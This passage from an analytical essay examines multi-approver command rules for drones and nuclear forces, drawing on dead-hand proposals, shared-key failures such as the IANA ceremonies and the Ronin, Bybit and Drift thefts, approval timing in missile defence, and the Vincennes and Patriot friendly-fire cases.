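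Deputies also bring back the danger of contradictory orders. If two officials are wrongly declared dead, one base may still accept their approvals while another accepts their deputies'. Two groups of three could then approve opposite orders without sharing a member. When every base uses the same list of n members, any two groups of m approvers share at least 2m − n people. That minimum falls by d when a base may be using an old list on which d seats have different holders. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two such seats reduce it from three people to one, and preventing contradictory orders then depends on that person being honest.

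### Evidence, delay and limits on power

Perimeter's designers required signs of a nuclear explosion as well as a loss of communications. A conspirator can cut a telephone line much more easily than he can fake a nuclear explosion. If the communications check gave a false alarm one time in a hundred and the explosion sensors one time in ten thousand, both would do so together only one time in a million, assuming the errors were independent. But an accidental nuclear explosion near the capital could trigger both signals at once, much as McNamara feared. Smaller emergencies may also lack a signal as distinctive as a nuclear blast. From a distant drone base, the killing of two officials by gunmen may look the same as a network fault or a coup.

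If the system imposes a delay, as in the wallet scheme, a missing official has time to object. This works only if she has a channel that her colleagues can't block, and an official held in a cell would not have one. Her failure to answer also proves only that she is unavailable, so plotters who had killed her would pass the test. A one-hour delay is too long for air defence when a missile is ten minutes away. It makes more sense before a domestic deployment that can wait until the next morning.

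Where there is no time to wait, the law can limit what the fallback allows. Feaver and Geers find the case for predelegation much stronger for defensive weapons, which have little time to work and may do less harm if misused. A drone force could likewise let a duty officer shoot down incoming missiles when the quorum does not respond, but not use force against people on the ground. Eisenhower's limits existed only on paper, but a machine could enforce such limits more strictly if it could reliably tell the two kinds of target apart and the officer could not change its settings.

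Eisenhower's instructions also expired once a commander could communicate with the president or his successor. Feaver and Geers expect that returning control to civilians would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. Araghchi's account of Iran's isolated units suggests that this is because a cancellation has to reach the people it is meant to stop. Authority that lapses after a fixed number of hours doesn't need a cancellation message, but in a long war it may lapse while the approvers are still missing, leaving the force unable to act.

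### The argument over an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed using AI because they feared that a living president would have too little time to respond to an attack. A missile launched from land takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and one launched from a submarine about 15, but newer weapons might leave a president six minutes at most. Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance, and the AI system would detect an attack, select one of those responses and order it.

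Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, acknowledged that AI had failed in many ways and could not learn from repeated nuclear wars as a program learns from repeated games of Go. They also listed alternatives, including a force that could absorb a first strike and still retaliate. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

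The proposal would leave more decisions to a machine than Perimeter does. Perimeter's reserve posts act alone only after the leadership has enabled them and then gone silent, while the AI system could act on its own assessment with the president alive and reachable. Podvig considers the assessment of early-warning data the most dangerous step to automate, and Lowther and McGiffin wanted to speed up that step. Their alternative of a force that can survive a first strike addresses the same problem with less risk, because a president who can wait does not need to trust a warning, but the command system would also have to survive.

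The United States has no automatic trigger of this kind, as far as public evidence shows. North Korea has come closer to one. Its 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the leader's command system, according to Davenport's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (2022). That condition is much looser than death or lost contact, and the wording doesn't specify whether officers or machines would act. The country's 2026 constitution also allows Kim Jong Un to delegate launch authority, according to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026).

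The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI is entering nuclear systems faster than the safeguards needed to manage it. It calls for every nuclear-armed country to review how its systems could fail.

Besides surviving an attack, governments may want automation to make their threats more credible. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment with members of the British parliament and the public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if countries such as Britain came to its aid. They found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. Survey answers are only a rough guide to what a government would do in a real crisis. But this kind of threat works by convincing the other side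 that nobody will call off the strike, and if the system triggered by mistake, it might be impossible to stop.

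## Failures of shared-key systems in operation

No dead-hand system has had to respond to a real attack, but people use shared keys every day to move money, count votes and secure the internet. Several of these systems have failed publicly, some because an approver lost a key or could not travel, and others because approvers signed something they did not understand.

### Two ways to share control

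Shamir's method hides a secret on a curve so that too few shares reveal nothing about it. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks a random number, say 5, and draws the line 7 + 5x, using arithmetic that returns to 0 after 10, much as a clock returns to 1 after 12. The three people receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 1, 6 and 0. The first two people can subtract their values to find the slope, 5, then subtract the slope from 1 to get −4, which is 7 in this arithmetic. The first person alone knows only that the line has the value 1 at x = 1. Exactly one such line exists for each of the eleven possible secrets, so he learns nothing about the secret. For a threshold of m, the formula has m − 1 random coefficients, and any m points determine it.

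In a multisignature wallet, which many companies use to hold digital currency, each approver has a complete key rather than a share of one. A program releases the money once it has the required number of valid signatures. Nobody has to assemble a master key, so no computer holds one for a thief to steal. But the approvers can sign at different times and in different places, which lets an attacker collect signatures one by one. The program also checks only that each signature matches the transaction, not whether the signer understood what they were signing.

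### A lost key and a jammed safe

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic body for cryptographers, could not read the result of its election. According to its statement, quoted in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three had to take part, so that no two could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. One trustee, Moti Yung, permanently lost his part, so nobody could count the votes for three directors and four officers.

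The first vote had closed on 16 November. According to IACR (2025), a second vote ran from 21 November to 20 December, so one lost key delayed the result by at least 34 days. Heise online's *WTF* reports that for the second vote the association adopted a 2-of-3 rule and a set procedure for handling keys. Yung resigned as a trustee. Michel Abdalla replaced him, according to Turner, an editor at the news site DIGIT. Abdalla was the association's president, and his office was among those up for election.

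Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key during an election. A 3-of-3 rule then fails in 5.9% of elections and a 2-of-3 rule in 0.12%. But under 2-of-3, two dishonest trustees can decrypt the votes, which the old 3-of-3 rule was meant to prevent. The association could have kept that protection and tolerated one lost key by adding a fourth trustee and using a 3-of-4 rule, which would fail in 0.23% of elections.

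The internet's root key has a more forgiving threshold. When a computer looks up a website's address, digital signatures can confirm that nobody has tampered with the answer, and the chain of signatures leads back to this key. IANA, which manages the key, keeps it in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Volunteers from around the world hold physical keys to deposit boxes that contain smart cards. Any three of seven cards activate a device, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the volunteers. About four times a year, a group of volunteers meets to sign the working keys for a three-month period.

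On 11 February 2020, the day before one of these ceremonies was scheduled, staff in El Segundo tried to replace the lock on the safe that held the signing devices and then could not open the safe. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days. The ceremony took place on 15 February. It was the first in ten years that IANA had been unable to complete on the planned day or the standby day after it.

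The approvers had all come and were willing to sign, so changing the threshold m would not have opened the safe. The delay also nearly caused a quorum failure, because the volunteers had flights home. Davies, who runs IANA, lists "maintaining quorum" among the worries of those two days in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020). Davies did not know whether the locksmith would finish before too many volunteers had to leave. Three volunteers, the minimum for a quorum, were able to stay.

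Internet users noticed nothing when IANA postponed its root key signing ceremony in 2020. IANA promised in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that service would continue, because the ceremony was preparing signatures for April to June, which were not needed for more than six weeks. IANA also had a complete duplicate facility in Virginia. A military quorum can duplicate its equipment too, but it can't collect approvals in advance for an attack that nobody has foreseen.

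### Approvals sent by courier

Ten weeks later the equipment worked, but the approvers could not travel. The ceremony was due to take place in Culpeper on 23 April 2020. The pandemic had restricted flights, IANA's staff were in Los Angeles, and most of the volunteers lived abroad, in countries such as Mauritius, Russia and Uruguay. IANA had spread the volunteers around the world to make collusion harder, but Davies observed that in an emergency of this kind their dispersal is "basically your worst enemy".

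The system's designers had allowed for operations without the minimum number of volunteers in a disaster, but nobody had defined exactly when that exception applied. IANA listed its options in rough order of severity. The mildest included changing the date or using the other site, and the most severe was to proceed with fewer than three volunteers present. The board of ICANN, IANA's parent organization, then approved the plan.

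Four of the seven volunteers sent their deposit-box keys to four stand-ins in Los Angeles. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*, the volunteers wrapped the keys in opaque material and sealed them in tamper-evident bags. Staff were to open the bags only during the ceremony, while the owners watched by video. The independent auditor also watched remotely. Staff were to return the keys by courier afterwards.

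The ceremony still used enough cards to satisfy the 3-of-7 rule, but employees of one organization and its affiliate now held every key they needed. A volunteer could object over the video link but could no longer stop the ceremony by refusing to open her box. Anyone able to give orders to those employees could have obtained all the approvals at once, so the approvers' independence depended on their employer's honesty for the length of the ceremony.

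The volunteers had never had complete physical control, however. IANA had previously drilled open the boxes of two volunteers who resigned. Davies explains that the system is meant mainly to prevent undetected access, because IANA can replace the root key if it discovers an intrusion. The sealed bags and the public video preserved much of that protection. They would do much less to protect a command system for armed drones, because detecting an illegitimate strike afterwards does not help its victims.

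At the April ceremony, IANA also signed nine months of keys instead of three, so that it would not need another ceremony before February 2021. It released the signatures three months at a time. Davies describes this as balancing the risk that no ceremony could be held against the risk of creating signatures so far ahead. Like military predelegation, signatures made in advance keep a system working while its approvers are out of reach, but they can't reflect anything the approvers learn later.

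### Approvals that thieves obtained

In March 2022 thieves took about $620 million from the Ronin bridge, which moved digital currency in and out of an online game. Each withdrawal needed approval from any five of the bridge's nine validator computers. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of them, and the thieves took over all four by breaking into its systems. They got the fifth approval by signing for the Axie DAO, a partner organization that had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during heavy traffic in November 2021. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

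An attacker could therefore satisfy a rule that appeared to need five separate approvals by breaking into one company. The permission resembled IANA's emergency measure because in both cases one party lent its approval to another to keep a service running. IANA planned the return of the keys as part of the ceremony, while the Axie DAO's permission stayed in force for months after it was no longer needed.

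Thieves stole nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025, according to *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026). The exchange's wallet needed three approvals, and three approvers gave them. The thieves had tampered with the web page where the approvers reviewed transactions, so it showed a routine transfer while the instruction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. All three approvers were honest and had kept their keys safe, but they relied on the same false display.

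Drift Protocol, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026, again without the theft of any approver's key. The security company BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Any two of the five members of Drift's security council could change the platform's settings, and the changes took effect at once. A Solana transaction normally expires soon after signing unless someone submits it. An optional feature called a durable nonce keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, and the thieves combined this feature with misleading requests:

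1. By 23 March at least two council members had signed transactions that would not expire.
2. On 27 March Drift replaced a member of the council, which made those approvals void. By 30 March the thieves had again collected the two they needed.
3. On 1 April they waited for Drift to complete a legitimate test withdrawal. About a minute later they submitted the signed transactions, which made them the platform's administrators.
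4. They had the platform accept a nearly worthless token of their own as valuable collateral, raised the withdrawal limits, and emptied the accounts in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

The council members' signatures changed who controlled the platform, and the new administrators could then make those withdrawals within its rules without the members approving any of them. A command quorum has the same weakness if the three officials who can send out drones can also change the list of approvers, because a conspirator then needs to deceive them only once.

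Approvals that never expire also help a plotter who is willing to wait. If officials' consent to a deployment remained valid indefinitely, a president could collect one official's consent during a riot, another's during a flood and a third's during a terrorist alert, then use all three after the emergencies had ended. IANA's advance signatures were safer because each batch covered a fixed period and the volunteers knew what the signatures were for. An approval for a military order could likewise specify the force, the place and the hour it expires.

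When software gives the approvals, a thief doesn't have to deceive a person. In October 2026 Binance, the largest currency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion from wallets that pay customers automatically. Donnelly (2026) reports in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that Binance's own systems signed every transaction the thieves wrote. To take over one wallet, the thieves needed an instruction with the right serial number, which changed every few seconds, so they had the wallet sign fifty versions with consecutive numbers, one of which matched. A human approver would probably have questioned the second or third request. A government that used AI agents as approvers would need them to notice such patterns too.

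### Which failures a different threshold would have prevented

| Case | Rule | What failed | Loss | Time to recover | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptology election, 2025 | 3-of-3 | One trustee lost a key | The election result | 34 days, until a new vote closed | 2-of-3 rule; set procedure for keys |
| Root-key ceremony, February 2020 | 3-of-7 | Safe lock jammed | None | 3 days | New lock; more open maintenance |
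| Root-key ceremony, April 2020 | 3-of-7 | Approvers could not travel | Independence of the approvers | None needed; held on the planned date | Clearer disaster rules |
| Ronin, 2022 | 5-of-9 | Break-in at one company; permission not revoked | About $620 million | About 3 months until the bridge reopened | Threshold raised to eight |
| Bybit, 2025 | Three approvals | False display | Nearly $1.5 billion | About 3 days to replace the missing funds | Wallet provider rebuilt its systems |
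| Drift, 2026 | 2-of-5 | Misleading requests; no expiry or delay | About $285 million | Relaunch dependent on two audits | Outside approvers; delays; no durable nonces |

The cryptology election is the only case in which a different m would certainly have prevented the failure. Two trustees still had their keys, so a 2-of-3 rule would have produced a result.

The approvals that the thieves held at Ronin and Drift would not have met a higher threshold. But thieves stop collecting approvals once they have enough, so nobody knows whether they could have obtained one more. Suppose each of Drift's five council members had, independently, a 40% chance of approving a misleading request. The thieves would then have succeeded 66% of the time under 2-of-5, 32% under 3-of-5 and 9% under 4-of-5. These reductions are useful but still leave a large risk for a platform holding hundreds of millions of dollars.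 The calculation also assumes that the approvers do not consult one another. If the third member had telephoned the first two to ask what the request was for, the plan might have failed.

Ronin's operators raised the threshold from five of nine validators to eight, which meant that two missing validators would stop all withdrawals. Moving some of Sky Mavis's four validators to other organizations would have addressed the weakness more directly, because a break-in at one company would have given an attacker fewer approvals toward the same threshold.

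At Bybit, requiring five approvals instead of three would have achieved little if the two additional approvers had used the same web page. A single approver who checked the instruction with separate software could have stopped the theft. EtherWorld's *Drift Maps a $150M Recovery Path With Tether* lists such a check among Drift's planned changes, along with dedicated signing devices and enforced delays. Drift also promised a new group of approvers that would include people from outside the company. None of these measures depends on m, the number of approvals required. The equivalent for the five officials who control the army's drones would be to see the order and the evidence for it through systems that different people maintain.

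A lower threshold would not have helped the root-key ceremonies much either, because in April 2020 even a threshold of one would have required a volunteer to travel or to send her key to someone else.

A delay would probably have saved more money at Drift than a third approval. The thieves needed only minutes, and if the change of administrator had been delayed by a day, the council could have cancelled it. But a delay helps only if someone is watching for illegitimate orders, and at Ronin nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a customer could not withdraw funds.

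### How far these cases apply to military commands

Thefts are much easier to find than lockouts. A large theft shows up on a public ledger within minutes, and the victims complain. When the owners of a shared wallet lose too many keys, the money stays where it is, and an outsider can't distinguish it from savings. Mouallem and Eyal noted the lack of public statistics on lost credentials, and this difficulty is one reason for it. A count of known cases would suggest that shared-key systems fail mostly through theft, even if lost keys caused far more failures.

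The number of systems that could have failed is also mostly unknown. Four thefts among a hundred wallets would be a far higher failure rate than four among a million. The root key is an exception, because IANA numbers its ceremonies. Of the first 41, one was late and one went ahead under emergency rules. Both disruptions came within ten weeks, after almost ten years without one, so the earlier record would have been a poor basis for predicting 2020.

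The liveness failures in the table were all accidents, and thieves who want money gain nothing by blocking a payment. An enemy about to attack a country would benefit greatly from blocking its orders, and would look for enough approvers to block them as hard as Drift's thieves looked for two signatures. The approvers in these cases also faced no violence, whereas officials in a coup might.

Organizations can sometimes recover from the failure of a shared-key system. Hackers took $320 million from the Liquid Network in September 2026 and returned most of it after the operators fixed the flaw (Deutscher, 2026, *Hackers steal $320M in bitcoin from Liquid Network, return most of it*). They had emptied about 95% of a wallet that a federation of companies held jointly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers drain $320 million in Bitcoin from Liquid Network*. About 44% of the money taken from Binance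 was frozen before the thieves could spend it, Bybit borrowed and bought enough currency to cover its loss within days, and the cryptologists voted again. A missile strike cannot be undone or made good in these ways, so the designers of a command quorum have less room to learn from failures as these organizations did.

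## How long approvals take and how long missile and drone defence allows

Bybit had days to replace its stolen currency. Officials deciding whether to shoot at an incoming missile may have minutes, and they don't get all of them. The time between an enemy's launch and the impact divides into five parts:

- Detection: sensors pick up the missile and work out where it is going.
- Notification: the warning reaches the approvers.
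- Deliberation: each approver reads the warning and makes up her mind.
- Approval: enough answers travel back to make the command valid.
- Execution: the interceptor leaves its launcher and reaches the target.

The choice of threshold affects only deliberation and approval. The other three parts use up some of the available time before the first vote can be counted.

### Waiting for the m-th answer

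When the system asks all the approvers at once, the command becomes valid as soon as m of them consent, so the slower ones don't delay it.

Suppose five approvers would all consent, each taking two minutes on average to read the request and answer it. Suppose also that their response times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, so that many answers come quickly and a few take far longer. With five people still to answer, the first reply takes 2/5 of a minute on average. Four are then left, so the next takes another 2/4, and so on. The average wait for m approvals is

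2 × (1/5 + 1/4 + … + 1/(6 − m)) minutes.

| Rule | Average wait | Approved within 1 minute | Within 2 minutes | Within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 0.4 minutes | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.9 minutes | 65% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 1.6 minutes | 31% | 74% | 99.5% |
| 4-of-5 | 2.6 minutes | 8% | 39% | 94% |
| 5-of-5 | 4.6 minutes | 1% | 10% | 65% |

The average wait is a poor guide to whether a rule meets a deadline. Under a 3-of-5 rule the average is less than two minutes, yet a quarter of commands miss a two-minute deadline. Naming more approvers shortens the wait because more people can answer. A 4-of-7 rule needs one more approval than 3-of-5, but its average wait is slightly shorter, at 1.5 minutes.

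The best threshold also depends on the deadline. The probability model set u, the chance that an approver fails to consent in time, at 10%, which corresponds to a deadline of 4.6 minutes with these response times. A one-minute deadline raises u to 61%. If κ is 1 and each approver has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the best rule then drops from 3-of-5 to 1-of-5. If κ is 10, the best rule is 2-of-5, which would still miss the deadline 35% of the time.

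The two-minute average is only an illustration, and the exponential model overstates the chance of meeting short deadlines because it allows instant answers. If nobody can unlock a device, read a warning and reply in under 30 seconds, a 3-of-5 quorum meets a one-minute deadline 8% of the time instead of 31%. Delays also tend to coincide, since most of the approvers would be asleep during an attack at three in the morning.

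### How much time each kind of attack leaves

| Threat | Time available | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile from land | About 30 minutes of flight | Asserted by Lowther and McGiffin |
| Missile from a submarine | About 15 minutes of flight | Asserted by Lowther and McGiffin |
| Ballistic missile fired from 500 km away | About 5 minutes 20 seconds of flight | Calculated, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curve |
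| Missile skimming the sea towards a ship | About 90 seconds after it comes over the horizon | Calculated for a radar 20 metres up and a missile flying 5 metres up at 300 metres a second |
| Small drone first seen 2 km away | 80 seconds | Calculated for a speed of 25 metres a second |

For the 500 km missile, suppose detection and tracking take a minute, alerting the approvers takes 20 seconds and the interceptor needs a minute to reach its target. That leaves three minutes for deliberation and approval, which would be enough for a 3-of-5 quorum in 92% of cases and a 4-of-5 quorum in 69%. For the small drone, if everything else takes 20 seconds, one minute remains and the 3-of-5 quorum usually fails to approve in time. A faster drone, or one that comes out from behind a building, leaves less time.

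Some planned defences would leave little time for approval even against intercontinental missiles. The January 2025 order for what became Golden Dome, the proposed American missile shield, called for interceptors in orbit that hit a missile while its engines are still burning. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes. If the burn lasts four minutes, with one minute needed for tracking and two for the interceptor's flight, the approvers have a minute at most, although the warhead is still nearly half an hour from its target.

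Recent American efforts to speed up drone defence mostly concern the historically lengthy approvals for buying and fielding anti-drone weapons. Shortening these approvals does not reduce the seconds an operator needs before firing. In October 2026 a spokesperson for the national counter-drone task force rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The guidance that followed was meant to shorten the approvals (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

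### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship destroyed the airliner seven minutes after detecting its take-off. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat, according to the official investigation quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

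The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor. The crew misread their own combat system's data and concluded that the plane was descending towards them at a fighter's speed (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*). Investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. They also faulted an officer for not adequately verifying the information he gave the captain (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*).

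Rogers probably had time to get more approvals. With the response times assumed above, there is a 97% chance that three of five approvers would have answered within 3 minutes 40 seconds. But if they had relied on the same spoken reports as Rogers, they would have thought they were approving an attack on a descending fighter.

An approver on another ship might have identified the aircraft correctly. The frigate USS Sides was tracking it too and identified it as non-hostile, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a secondary account. It did so only seconds before the Vincennes fired, so a warning might have come too late. Requiring the frigate's consent would have worked better, because the Vincennes could not have fired while the frigate's crew was still deciding. But the same requirement would have left the Vincennes undefended if the aircraft had been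 a fighter and the frigate's crew had been slow to decide.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, batteries of the American Patriot air-defence missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

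The board also concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. So the delay from seeking approval might have saved the aircraft, even if the approver had no information of her own. Someone at headquarters with more information about the airspace could have helped more, but part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring unit.

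Ten days later a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and criticized its largely automatic operation. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board wanted operators to have more control.

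Those numbers affect the cost ratio κ, which accounts for how often each kind of occasion arises. When thousands of friendly aircraft cross a battery's radar for every enemy missile, a small chance of misidentifying each one can outweigh the danger of firing late. A second approver is then worth some delay, provided she has a separate source of information. During a mass attack on a city with no friendly aircraft in the sky, the same delay could lead to far more deaths than it prevents.

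### Approving an envelope instead of each shot

If forty drones attack an air base and a 3-of-5 quorum decides on them one at a time, at 1.6 minutes each, the decisions take more than an hour. The quorum can avoid this delay by approving an envelope in advance, which is a set of limits within which the machine may fire without further approval. At six in the evening, for example, three officials might authorize the base's defences to shoot down missiles and uncrewed aircraft within 5 km of the runway until six the next morning, using no more than sixty interceptors.

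This is a narrow form of predelegation. The officials deliberate earlier, when they can read the intelligence, telephone one another and refuse. The approval also expires, unlike the signatures that thieves collected in advance to steal from Drift.

A machine can enforce some of these limits better than others. It can check the time, a map position and the number of shots fired fairly reliably. A limit on the class of target depends on identification, which failed in 1988 and 2003. Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile, so an envelope permitting fire at missiles would have permitted that shot. Limits on place and time would therefore have to keep the machine away from friendly and civilian traffic, for example by closing the airspace around the base, without relying on it to recognize an airliner.

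A cap on shots limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen approval, but an attacker can exhaust it by sending cheap decoys first. A high cap with an early alert would let the quorum consider an extension before the interceptors run out. If the cap is sixty shots and the alert goes out after thirty, the officials have until the remaining thirty are used to decide whether to allow more.

### US Directive 3000.09

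The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) already treats defence against sudden attacks as a special case. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input once activated. It requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and three to approve them again before fielding. These 3-of-3 rules govern whether the military may develop and field a weapon. The directive sets no number of approvers for using one, and requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

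A weapon can skip the senior review if it meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- It selects and engages materiel, meaning equipment, as its targets.
- It provides local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, in which the enemy sends more weapons than the defenders can handle one by one.
- It protects an installation with personnel or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

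A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against materiel targets, even when the attack is not time-critical. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and approval through ordinary procurement.

The directive also contains part of an envelope. Weapons must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no general cap on shots, and nobody outside the chain of command has to agree to the limits. Its definition of failure also takes liveness into account, stating that minimizing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

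These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest in March, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December 2026.

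Gallego (2026), a US senator, doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that a foreign adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause friendly fire. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Since the exemptions depend on those terms, a loose reading could let a weapon avoid the three-official review.

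### Buying time by being able to wait

Some nuclear strategists argue that short deadlines result partly from how a country has built its forces. Winnefeld (2019) makes this case in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, drawing on his experience as a former head of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. In the minutes after a warning, staff must connect the president to the command system, verify his identity, and brief him on the enemy's intentions, the possible responses and their consequences. The president must also judge whether the attack is real. Winnefeld fears that the president may doubt a real attack and do nothing, or believe a false alarm and launch missiles that nobody can recall.

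His remedy, which he calls "decide under attack", is an order that takes effect a few hours later. Submarines, bombers that had already taken off and any surviving land-based missiles would carry it out. The president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the response would go ahead if the attack was real and killed him. He could still choose to launch immediately if he was certain.

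Winnefeld accepts the risk that a false warning might lead to an order that nobody can then cancel, because the command system has failed or the president is incapacitated with no successor available. He judges the odds minuscule but doesn't measure them, and he treats the events as coinciding only by chance. However, he mentions elsewhere that a cyberattack could produce a false warning, and an attacker capable of that might also try to cut the president off.

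Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, also wants to give leaders longer to decide. Late in the Cold War, by one estimate, the United States could launch about 90% of its Minuteman missiles within three minutes of receiving a valid order. Critics of this readiness point to false alarms, including one in 1995 when Russia went on alert over a Norwegian research rocket. Many want to make rapid launch physically impossible. Ford would keep it possible but make leaders less tempted to use it, by building missile defences and a command system that can survive an attack.

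If a response can wait three hours, even a 5-of-5 rule has time to collect its approvals, as long as the approvers survive and can communicate. This is a strong argument against letting one person launch a retaliatory strike for the sake of speed, since a country can still retaliate the day after an attack. It doesn't apply to interception, which must happen before the missile or drone hits.

### Commands that can wait

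Most uses of force inside a country don't have to be approved within a missile's flight time. Moving drones into a city to control a protest usually takes hours of preparation, so an official can read the order or call a lawyer without adding much delay. If the five approvers took an average of 20 minutes each instead of two minutes, all five would still answer within two hours 99% of the time. At that pace, the main threat to a lawful deployment is an approver who refuses or can't be reached, so the designer can choose the threshold without worrying much about speed.

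There are exceptions, such as gunmen attacking the capital, where an hour's delay could lead to many deaths. But a president planning to misuse the drones would also describe his order as urgent, and a rule that relaxes the threshold whenever someone declares an emergency would let him act with fewer approvals. He would gain less from a rule that limits fast action to shooting down incoming missiles and drones, since he would have to deceive the sensors or tamper with the machine. Under that rule, however, the full quorum's approval would come late in a few real emergencies on the ground.

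## Approvals over jammed and broken military networks

The response times in the 3-of-5 examples are for a network that delivers every request and answer. In a war, an enemy may jam radios, cut cables or bomb a relay station, and an approval has no effect if it never reaches the drones.

### Five approvers at three sites

Suppose the defence minister and the attorney general work in the capital, the army's commander and the judge in a northern bunker, and the leader of the opposition in a southern city. The AI system that directs the drones runs at one of these sites and needs three of the five approvals. The network can be whole or break in four ways:

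| State of the network | Largest connected group | System in the capital | System in the bunker | System in the southern city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 5 approvers | Can act | Can act | Can act |
| Capital isolated | 3 approvers | Blocked | Can act | Can act |
| Bunker isolated | 3 approvers | Can act | Blocked | Can act |
| Southern city isolated | 4 approvers | Can act | Can act | Blocked |
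| All three isolated | 2 approvers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

If a network break isolates any one site, at least three approvers can still reach one another, but they can't command a system on the other side of the break. The system's location also affects how many absent approvers it can tolerate. If each approver is unavailable 10% of the time and a break isolates one site at random, a system in the capital or the bunker gets its three approvals 56% of the time, compared with 49% for one in the southern city. Running a copy at every site raises the figure to 80%, because the larger group of connected approvers always has a copy on its side. But a corrupt approver who can reach both sides of the break could then complete a quorum on each.

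Two sites would be worse than three, because one of them would have to house at least three of the five approvers, and losing it would leave too few to approve any command. If a fourth site with a sixth approver were added, the network could split into two halves with three approvers each. A threshold of three would let the halves issue contradictory orders, and a threshold of four would let neither act. An odd number of approvers prevents such ties, as does an odd number of equally staffed sites.

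If a cable joins each pair of the three sites, messages between two sites can go through the third when their direct cable is cut, so an attacker has to cut two cables to isolate a site. If each cable is down 10% of the time, independently of the others, the AI system's site is isolated 1% of the time. Drones in the field that depend on a single radio link with the same failure rate are cut off ten times as often.

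### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for about 45 minutes. Those missiles were a ninth of the country's land-based missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). An Air Force spokesman said one launch control centre had started transmitting in the wrong time slot (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). The general in charge said contact returned when crews isolated that centre and shut it down (*Closer to the Root Cause*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

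Air Force records used in VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong* attribute the fault to a circuit card that had come loose by a sixteenth of an inch. A maintenance worker had installed it about ten hours earlier. The Air Force had briefly lost the ability to monitor a whole squadron twice before, in June and August 1998.

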